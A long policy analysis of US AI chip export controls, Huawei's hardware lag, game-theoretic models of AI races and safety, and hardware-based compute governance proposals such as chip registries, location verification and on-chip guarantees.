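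- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and make them seek American permission to service restricted machines in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules.

Lawmakers had pushed for a fourth bill, on remote access, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The November rule already does much of what that bill proposed.

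### How large is the gap in exportable chips?

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the speed of the best Nvidia GPU with that of the best one Nvidia could export to China. In TPP, the B300 is 23.6 times as fast as the H20, the best chip available under the rules in force in 2025. Approving the H200 reduced the gap to 3.54 times. That equals the gap under the 2022 rules because the H800 and the H200 have the same peak speed as the H100.

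The gap in performance per dollar is smaller because the H20 and H200 cost less than the B300. It fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. If Nvidia raised the H200's price enough to cover the government's 25% share, the gap would be about 3.4 times.

The 23.6-fold figure overstates the disadvantage Chinese buyers faced. They could also buy Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has a TPP of about 12,500, so the B300 was only about 4.5 times as fast as the best chip they could get. Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge assuming that companies outside US control offer no comparable chips. TPP also doesn't account for memory. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100, which made it a good chip for inference despite its low TPP. The 2026 rule also limits memory bandwidth to close this gap in the old rules.

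The 3.54-fold figure compares the B300's 4-bit speed with the H200's 8-bit speed. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about 2.5 times as fast. The figure also leaves out AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as another eligible chip. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,900, just below the new limit, so the B300 has only 2.7 times the TPP of the best exportable chip. But the gap between the H200 and Nvidia's best chip is probably wider now than when Del Sozzo and colleagues measured it, because Nvidia's faster Vera Rubin GPUs have since come out.

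### What happened to Huawei after it lost TSMC

Huawei's phone processors show how losing access to a foundry can affect a strong chip designer. Huawei used TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2018, at about the same time as Apple, and TSMC's 5-nanometre process in October 2020, a month after US rules ended its access to the company. Huawei's phone sales fell from 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021.

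Huawei's Kirin processors returned in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro phone. The Chinese foundry SMIC made the chip, the Kirin 9000S, on a 7-nanometre process, five years after Huawei's first 7-nanometre chip from TSMC. Its single-core speed was about the same as that of Huawei's 2020 chip. In late 2025, TechInsights examined the next major version, the Kirin 9030, and found a denser process that still fell well short of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which was also five years old by then. Huawei therefore still made advanced phone chips after the cut-off, but the cut-off created a manufacturing lag of at least five years that had not shortened by the end of 2025.

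Huawei's accelerators followed a similar course. Its TSMC-made Ascend 910 could perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2019, twice as many as Nvidia's V100. Huawei's 910C reached about 780 trillion in 2025 by joining two dies, so the speed of Huawei's accelerators doubled only about every 3.7 years. AMD kept its access to TSMC and caught up with Nvidia on the same measure. The companies differ in other ways that matter, but the comparison suggests that Huawei fell behind mainly because of manufacturing.

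The next table shows Huawei's plans, using specifications it announced in September 2025. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since split the 960 into two chips and moved the training version forward by three quarters. Huawei had planned the 960 for the end of 2027, so the training version should now arrive in early 2027.

| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
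|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,500 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | From early 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 32,000 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 56,000 | 8 TB/s |

On these figures, the 960 will match the H100's peak speed more than four years after the H100 came out. In 2028, the 970 should still have less TPP than the B300 of 2025. Huawei hopes to do better in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, but that depends on fast HBM, which China has struggled to produce.

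Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910C chips and is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack at 16-bit arithmetic, but SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it needs about four times the power. China has plenty of electricity for large data centres, so the number of chips is a tighter limit than power.

### How many chips can China make?

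Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. The estimates probably differ mainly because SemiAnalysis included chips made from dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through intermediaries and stockpiled, whereas Kessler was describing what Huawei could produce in China. Some reports also count dies while others count finished chips, and each 910C contains two dies.

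Comparisons with Nvidia are more consistent. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. In Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, the computing capacity of Huawei's sales was 4.4% of Nvidia's. Even under the 2027 forecast, Huawei's output would grow by almost 30% a year if Nvidia's doubled each year.

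Forecasts for China's home market sound much more favourable to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports one such forecast from analysts, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, also reports that large gains are expected. These forecasts are compatible with Chinese companies making only a small share of the world's accelerators. If China imports few accelerators, its own companies can supply nearly the whole market without making many.

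SMIC's manufacturing is one limit on production. It makes advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet machines, which have to expose some layers several times, as Intel did in its failed 10-nanometre process. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's latest AI dies worked, up from 20% a year earlier. The improvement shows that SMIC and Huawei are learning, and SMIC can keep adding production lines as long as it can buy and service the older machines.

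HBM has become at least as serious a limit. Huawei bought large stocks of it, mostly from Samsung, before the December 2024 controls. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected those stocks to run out soon and estimated that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so CXMT's output would be enough for about 250,000 chips.

Later evidence supports the forecast of a shortage. According to Peddie, Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the price of the Ascend 950DT above $37,000, 20% to 50% more than Huawei had quoted two months earlier. If the chip meets its announced specifications, it provides about half an H100-equivalent, so a Chinese buyer pays about $74,000 per H100-equivalent, more than four times the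 B300's price per H100-equivalent. The price gap should be smaller for inference, because the 950DT's memory bandwidth is closer to the H200's.

China supplements the chips it makes with smuggled ones. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

### Do controls deny scale or protect a home market?

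The case for controls is that chipmakers improve by making chips, as memory makers did. A company that can't get good tools makes fewer working chips, learns less from them and has fewer sales over which to spread its design costs. Even if China eventually catches up, the controls also leave it with less computing capacity in the meantime.

The opposing argument is that controls remove Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market. Before the controls, a Chinese company had little reason to choose an Ascend chip over an Nvidia GPU, which had better software. Now it has to help make Ascend chips work. According to *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (The Irish Times, 2026), Huawei wants its chips to be able to run every AI model. If Chinese programmers spend years writing software for Ascend, Nvidia may not win them back when the controls end.

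Keeping Nvidia out of China leaves a large market to Huawei. Exporters applied to send 3.4 million H200s to China, which would cost roughly $100 billion at $30,000 each, although some applicants may have asked for more than they could sell. That many H200s equal more than six years of Huawei's output at its late-2025 rate. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so keeping Nvidia out does little to increase the number it sells today, but it does raise prices. Higher profits can pay for new factories, as they did for South Korean memory makers. The protected market will matter more once Chinese factories can make enough chips to compete for customers.

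Removing the US controls might not bring competition back, because Beijing can keep foreign chips out itself. China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, and set up national chip investment funds in 2014 and 2019. It added a third and largest fund, of about $47 billion, in 2024. The controls probably made this spending more urgent, but China would have spent a great deal anyway.

Research on earlier export controls gives some support to both sides. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the performance gap will last. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. Even so, the United States had no successful version of Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machine until Samuel Slater, an emigrant from England, got one working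 21 years after Arkwright's 1769 patent. The restrictions may not have caused much of that delay. And a single skilled emigrant could rebuild a spinning machine largely from memory, while an EUV machine depends on thousands of specialised suppliers.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) found that American suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% around the announcement of controls on their Chinese customers, a combined loss of some $130 billion. It found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. Controls that reduce a leader's revenue leave it with less to spend on research, but this is a weak objection in Nvidia's case. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter, only 2% of its revenue.

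*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* by Han, Jiang and Mei used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated. In fields where they grew further apart, Chinese companies patented more but were less productive. This fits both arguments, because separation can encourage Chinese companies to invent substitutes while leaving them with worse technology for some time. Neither study covers the years in which an effect on accelerators would be clearest, and patents are a poor guide to whether a factory can make working chips.

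DeepSeek, a common example of export controls encouraging innovation, wrote software to work around the slow connections between Nvidia's H800 chips. This is evidence of better algorithms, which other developers could copy, not of better Chinese hardware.

The two arguments apply to different controls. Restricting finished chips creates customers for Huawei, while restricting tools and HBM prevents Huawei from serving them. A government that banned Nvidia's chips but sold China EUV machines would help Huawei catch up. Tool controls may also backfire by giving Chinese toolmakers their first large customers, but this takes longer because the machines are so hard to build. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought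 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 13 years to get from its first demonstration machines in 2006 to volume production by its customers. China may be faster because it can learn from ASML's choices and hire experienced people, but large-scale production before 2030 seems unlikely.

Announcing controls in advance weakens them because buyers can stockpile. Huawei stockpiled HBM before the 2024 limits, and Chinese chipmakers bought so many machines ahead of expected restrictions that China provided 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, a share ASML expects to fall to about 20% in 2026. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, which could allow another round of stockpiling, although the bill's limits on servicing would also affect machines China already has.

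### What slower progress changes

Suppose the United States lets China buy chips that are one generation, or two years, behind the best. By the lag formula, the exported chips have 38% of the best chip's speed if performance doubles every 1.43 years, but 71% if it doubles every four, so the same export rule would give China nearly twice as much speed relative to the frontier. The AI Overwatch Act's 18-month ban on Blackwell would correspond to a performance gap of 2.1 times at the faster rate but only 1.3 times at the slower one.

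A fixed limit on TPP, such as the 21,000 in the January 2026 rule, matters less once Chinese companies can make chips that fast, which Huawei plans to do with the Ascend 970 in 2028. If Huawei is repeating steps that Nvidia has already taken, slower progress at the frontier wouldn't change that date, but Huawei would be closer to the frontier when it reached the limit. If a limit is a third of the best chip's speed today and a Chinese company reaches it in two years, its chip will be an eighth as fast as the best one if frontier performance doubles every 1.43 years, and almost a quarter as fast if doubling takes four years.

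Older exports would also stay useful for longer, so the number of chips the United States had already approved would matter more. A limit on the number of chips would then restrict China's capacity more reliably than a limit on their speed. The January rule has both, but its quantity limit depends on American sales of each chip model, not on how much computing China already owns.

China is already held back more by how few AI chips it has than by how slow they are. If every Ascend chip Huawei sold in the last quarter of 2025 had been a 910C, replacing each one with a chip as fast as Nvidia's B300 would have raised Huawei's share of new world capacity from 2.9% to only about 8.5%. Huawei would still have needed many more chips to compete with Nvidia.

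Slower progress also makes SMIC's lag less damaging. TSMC's next steps each add 10% to 20% to transistor density, while SMIC still has the larger gains of the 5- and 3-nanometre processes ahead of it. SMIC can get part of those gains with its present machines, but this takes many extra exposures and produces many defective chips. It needs EUV machines to make such chips cheaply and in large numbers, so tool controls can maintain the lead for some time even if limits on finished chips lose much of their effect.

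## How does the life of a hardware lead affect an AI race?

A long-lasting hardware lead gives its holder time to develop AI carefully, but doesn't force it to do so. If the lead will soon end, the holder is under pressure to use it before then. Both effects are hard to predict because a lead in chips turns into a much shorter lead in AI models. China's accelerators are years behind Nvidia's, but its models have been about seven months behind the best American ones.

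The hardware lead most likely to affect an AI race is the United States' lead over China. Hardware leads matter less between American developers, because most of them can buy or rent the same chips. Nvidia's lead over AMD therefore gives none of them much of an advantage.

### From chips to models

Better chips add to a country's total computing capacity, more capacity allows better models, and better models may bring economic or military power. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) skips most of these steps by assuming that a country's power in AI depends on its total computing capacity, and it leaves out improvements in training methods. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95% between the computation used for a model and its benchmark scores. Such a correlation is easiest to find among models that differ enormously in computation,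 so it is little help in comparing two developers whose resources differ by a factor of three.

Developers can also rent chips instead of owning them. OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing capacity, which grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About half of OpenAI's computation in 2025 went to serving customers, so not all extra capacity goes into better models.

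Better training methods let a follower do more with the same chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If everyone gets the new methods at the same time, a follower with 1/C of the leader's computing capacity reaches the leader's present level after

T = ln C/(g + a),

where g is the growth rate of the follower's capacity and a is the rate at which methods improve. Five American companies own about 14 times as much AI computing capacity as all Chinese companies together. If Chinese capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's has, it will take 2.8 years to reach today's American level. Better methods cut the lag in models to about 16 months.

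The measured lag is even shorter. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. The open-weight figure is probably lower because American companies such as Meta released some of the best open models of that period.

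Both estimates predate the summer of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since then because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If he is right, a seven-month lag now means a larger gap in ability than it did before.

Several things could explain why the lag is seven months instead of 16. American capacity is divided among at least five large developers. Chinese developers have used smuggled chips and rented Nvidia chips abroad, which the ownership figures leave out. They can also learn directly from American models.

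### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that learned by trial and error solved 47%.

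Developers can distil a rival's model too. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the companies' models improved.

Distillation shortens a follower's lag, but it is a poor way to get ahead because the follower learns from answers the leader's model can already give. The leader can make distillation harder by closing accounts or hiding its model's reasoning. A follower that uses an open-weight model doesn't have to train anything and needs only enough chips to run it.

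Running copied models still takes hardware, so chips may matter more for using AI than for inventing it. With 14 times as much capacity, American companies could run about 14 times as many copies of the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect access to chips to define national power because many AI agents working together could rival a skilled workforce.

A lead is more likely to bring an economic advantage than military domination. Companies can put more AI agents to work gradually, while military domination requires weapons that rivals can neither copy nor counter in time. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

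### Safety and speed in formal models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s. If the AI works safely, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

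Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), so the leader can choose s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the risk to 40%.

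The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams increase the risk. So does more information about a rival's progress, at least with two teams, because a leader that knows its rival is close will cut corners.

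A larger lead makes the race safer in this model only if enmity stays the same. If rivals expect the leader to dominate them, their enmity may grow along with its lead. If both double, the risk does not change.

Armstrong and colleagues model a race that happens all at once, so their model can't show how long a lead lasts. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams have to complete a series of steps, and careless teams move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. To stay ahead of a careless team that is 1.5 times as fast and avoids setbacks, a careful team must have finished a third of the race when the careless team starts.

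Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include computing power directly. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute a developer uses for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive the developer is. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are s to 1, and its chance of winning is its share of total performance. The exponent θ is the "safety tax", or how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

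When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes AI safer only if the safety tax, θ, is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29% when θ is 2 but rise by 19% when θ is 0.5. Slower progress in chips would keep compute expensive for longer, so by this reasoning it helps safety only if the safety tax is high.

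A hardware lead is like a discount on compute for one developer. In simulations by Jensen and colleagues, a very large discount makes a disaster unlikely, because rivals can't keep up and the favoured developer can afford both performance and safety. But a modest discount can make a disaster more likely, so policies that slightly widen a small lead could do harm. The result for very large discounts depends on the assumption that developers value performance only as a way to win. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many sample values but did not prove them in general.

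Stafford and Trager found that a leader far enough ahead may gain by sharing some technology with a rival that agrees to leave the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Their view of openness is more favourable than that of Armstrong and colleagues.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When three developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule, it lasts 69 months and the probability is 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a published scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less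 than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially.

Hardware growth limits how much time restraint can add. If a developer in Gan's model halves the share of compute it uses for research, the 18-month period lengthens only to 22 months, because its computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. If capacity doubles only once a year, Gan's formula gives 22.5 months with the full research share and 28.7 months with half of it, so the same restraint adds about six months instead of four.

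Even developers that want to stop may fail to do so. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that, once the risk is high enough, each prefer to stop if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, but if they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. Low trust is even worse, because a company that thinks its rival will never stop has little reason to stop.

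### Using a lead before it ends

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why a shift in power can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off. Suppose two states divide something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes everything that remains. The state that is stronger now would have a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 30% chance next year.

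Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the stronger state. If it keeps the peace, its rival can offer it at most 100 this year. Next year its chance of winning falls to 30%, so it can expect only the value of fighting then, 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120, so the stronger state attacks. An agreement that gave it 135 and its rival 65 would be better for both, but the rival can't make a binding promise to honour the agreement once it becomes the stronger one. If the first state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, peace would be worth up to 140 and it would not attack.

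A state that is about to lose its hardware lead might use its AI for coercion or cyberattacks while it still can, or deploy systems before it knows they are safe. How quickly the lead disappears matters as much as when. Hardware leads usually erode over years, and chips already in data centres keep working, so a rival catching up in chips is less likely to cause a crisis than a sudden advance in AI.

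After a sudden advance, the follower has the stronger reason to attack because it is losing power. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the early nuclear era. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

A state that expects its hardware lead to last ten years doesn't need to rush, so it can devote one of those years to safety. But it can also plan to dominate its rivals permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) could impose a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow.

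A short hardware lead makes domination harder only if rivals catch up in time. If AI went from automating engineering to surpassing scientists in 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, even a two-year lead in chips could last the whole period.

### Widen the lead, slow down or deter?

Amodei wants the United States to keep its hardware lead and use the time to make AI safer. In January 2026, he wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips and that the critical period for powerful AI would probably fall within those years, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In September, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants democratic countries to coordinate on the pace of AI without loosening export controls.

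The best reply is that the lead in models is too short for this plan. If American developers slowed down enough to lose a year and Chinese developers did not slow at all, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit. Amodei could answer that Chinese developers have fewer chips and learn partly from American models, so they would probably slow down too, though nobody has measured by how much. Bauschard also questions how China would react if the United States did gain an overwhelming advantage.

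Other critics think trying to lead makes everyone go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both capability and safety pushes others to race towards superintelligence too. He adds that a company can set an example on safety from second place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts part of this criticism, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he thinks a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices.

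*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the usual objection to slowing down, that less careful rivals would take over. Mowshowitz replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports the chip bills now before Congress. These positions are consistent because restricting a rival's chips widens a hardware lead without anyone having to build models faster.

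Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to prevent any state from gaining a decisive lead. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's AI project could start with espionage and hidden interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Large data centres are hard to defend, and building them underground could take three to five times as long. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a hardware lead has limited military value however long it lasts, because using it to seek domination would lead rivals to attack the hardware.

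*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence would slow AI progress without stopping it permanently, and that it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. States also have to recognise a dangerous project before they can deter it, which is harder when progress comes from better methods than when it comes from enormous new data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and clearly communicated escalation steps, which would reduce these dangers if rivals agreed to them.

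### Has any leader spent its lead on caution?

Public examples from 2025 of developers weighing safety against competition are minor. In July, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests, and it released the model in August. This was not OpenAI's most capable model, so the delay did little to reduce its lead. In April, OpenAI had said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

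Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. A joint pause would not require either company to give up its lead, but Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one.

In November 2026, Anthropic unilaterally postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to safety-related work. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

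Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. That is less than a quarter of the initial wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants regulators to require, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones. That is a real but modest use of a lead, and it is unclear how much Anthropic lost by it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently did not expect a serious loss. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders can't tell how far ahead it would otherwise have been.

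*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted in September that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was winning. That is a reason to question his motives, but a leader also risks the least by slowing down, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. Anthropic leads in models, not hardware, so its delay is weak evidence about what a country would do with a lasting hardware lead.

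The US government agreed to give up part of its hardware lead when it approved H200 sales to China. In return, it asked for a share of the revenue but not for any commitment on AI safety.

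## Can AI be governed through concentrated compute if the concentration may not last?

Governments could still regulate AI through its hardware if Nvidia lost its dominance, because nearly all of Nvidia's rivals also depend on TSMC. They would lose much of that power if a country outside their control built its own complete supply chain. The most ambitious proposals would put monitoring circuits inside AI chips, which could take five and a half to eight years. Nvidia may lose half its market share in that time, while TSMC's and ASML's leads are more likely to last.

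### Why regulate chips?

Compute governance means using control over AI hardware to monitor, limit or steer AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. But chips are physical objects, and computing power being used by one person is unavailable to others. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute easier to regulate than AI's other ingredients.

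| Property | Why compute has it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity | The size of the data centre |
| Quantifiable | Regulators can count chips and look up their speeds | Accurate records and specifications |
| Excludable | Owners can cut off users, and sellers can refuse buyers | For users, who owns the chips; for buyers, how many suppliers there are |
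| Made by a concentrated supply chain | Few companies make the chips, their memory and the machines behind them | Leads in manufacturing, lithography and memory |

Only the last property and the part of excludability that concerns buyers require a hardware lead. Detection may get easier when a follower makes the chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses about 2.4 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 rack for the same amount of 16-bit computation, so a data centre full of Huawei chips would be harder to hide.

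But Sastry and colleagues argue that concentration strengthens the other three properties. If a handful of suppliers make every advanced chip, a regulator can learn from their records how many exist and who bought them. Nvidia's dominance in chip design helps, but a regulator could get much the same information from TSMC.

### Five proposals

The table compares the main proposals. The times for the first three are rough estimates based on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to being usable.

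| Proposal | Who has to cooperate | Time to deploy | If a second supply chain appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by cloud companies | Cloud companies and their governments | Months | Still covers those companies, whoever makes their chips |
| Chip registry | Designers, foundries, sellers and owners | One to three years | Misses chips from factories that don't take part |
| Location verification | Designers and owners | One to three years | Covers only participating designers' chips |
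| On-chip guarantees | Designers, foundries and the governments relying on them | 5.5 to 8 years | A country can make chips without them |
| International training caps | The United States, China and other countries with large data centres | Depends on negotiations | The new chipmaking country has to consent |

One proposal would have cloud companies check the identity of large customers and report large training runs to the government. They already record how many chips each customer uses for billing. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, an amount of computing that Sastry and colleagues estimated would cost at least $100 million to rent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

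Cloud companies can also often tell training from other work without reading a customer's code. Ansari cites a test in which software did this with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested this method against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer could also divide a job among several cloud companies. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which a customer could split into 58 jobs of 10^22 each. Cloud companies would have to share information to notice the split.

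In a **chip registry**, each chip would have a unique identifier, and sellers would report every transfer. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose also registering chip factories and some of their equipment, with random inspections to check the records. They expect a census would find most existing chips fairly easily, because a few large companies own so many.

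Finding most of the chips already sold may not be enough. If a census missed 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025, the missing chips would have about 100 times the capacity that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes in *The Closing Window* that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold. New chips come from a few factories, while old ones may have passed through several resellers or been smuggled across a border. A registry that starts late is therefore harder to complete, even if the supply chain is still just as concentrated.

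To verify a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. If someone smuggled a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds.

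Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure circuits that could sign the replies, so the method could cover some existing chips as well as new ones. An owner who wanted to hide a chip could disconnect it, so there has to be some penalty when a chip doesn't reply. The Chip Security Act would make this method one of the accepted ways to track exported chips.

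**On-chip guarantees.** A more ambitious design would let a chip prove what it has been used for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, FlexHEG. It seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, which everything going in or out passes through. The second processor could certify that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

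FlexHEG could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds a limit. Governments could update the rules through the chip's software, and a chip that missed an update would stop working. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years. Ansari found that nobody had yet manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks.

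Rival governments would also have to trust the factories that make the security parts. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed testing. If a saboteur altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. If the saboteur altered only 100, the chance would fall to about 10%. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a large secret training project than to prevent the theft of a single model, which might require only one altered device.

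**International training caps.** In the agreement Barnett analyses, countries would ban training runs above a set number of operations and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips and restrict research into ways around the cap. People could keep using existing models. A basic version could start with inspections, which Ansari considers possible now, and with satellite images and electricity records. A version that countries could trust without inspectors seeing their AI work would probably need on-chip guarantees.

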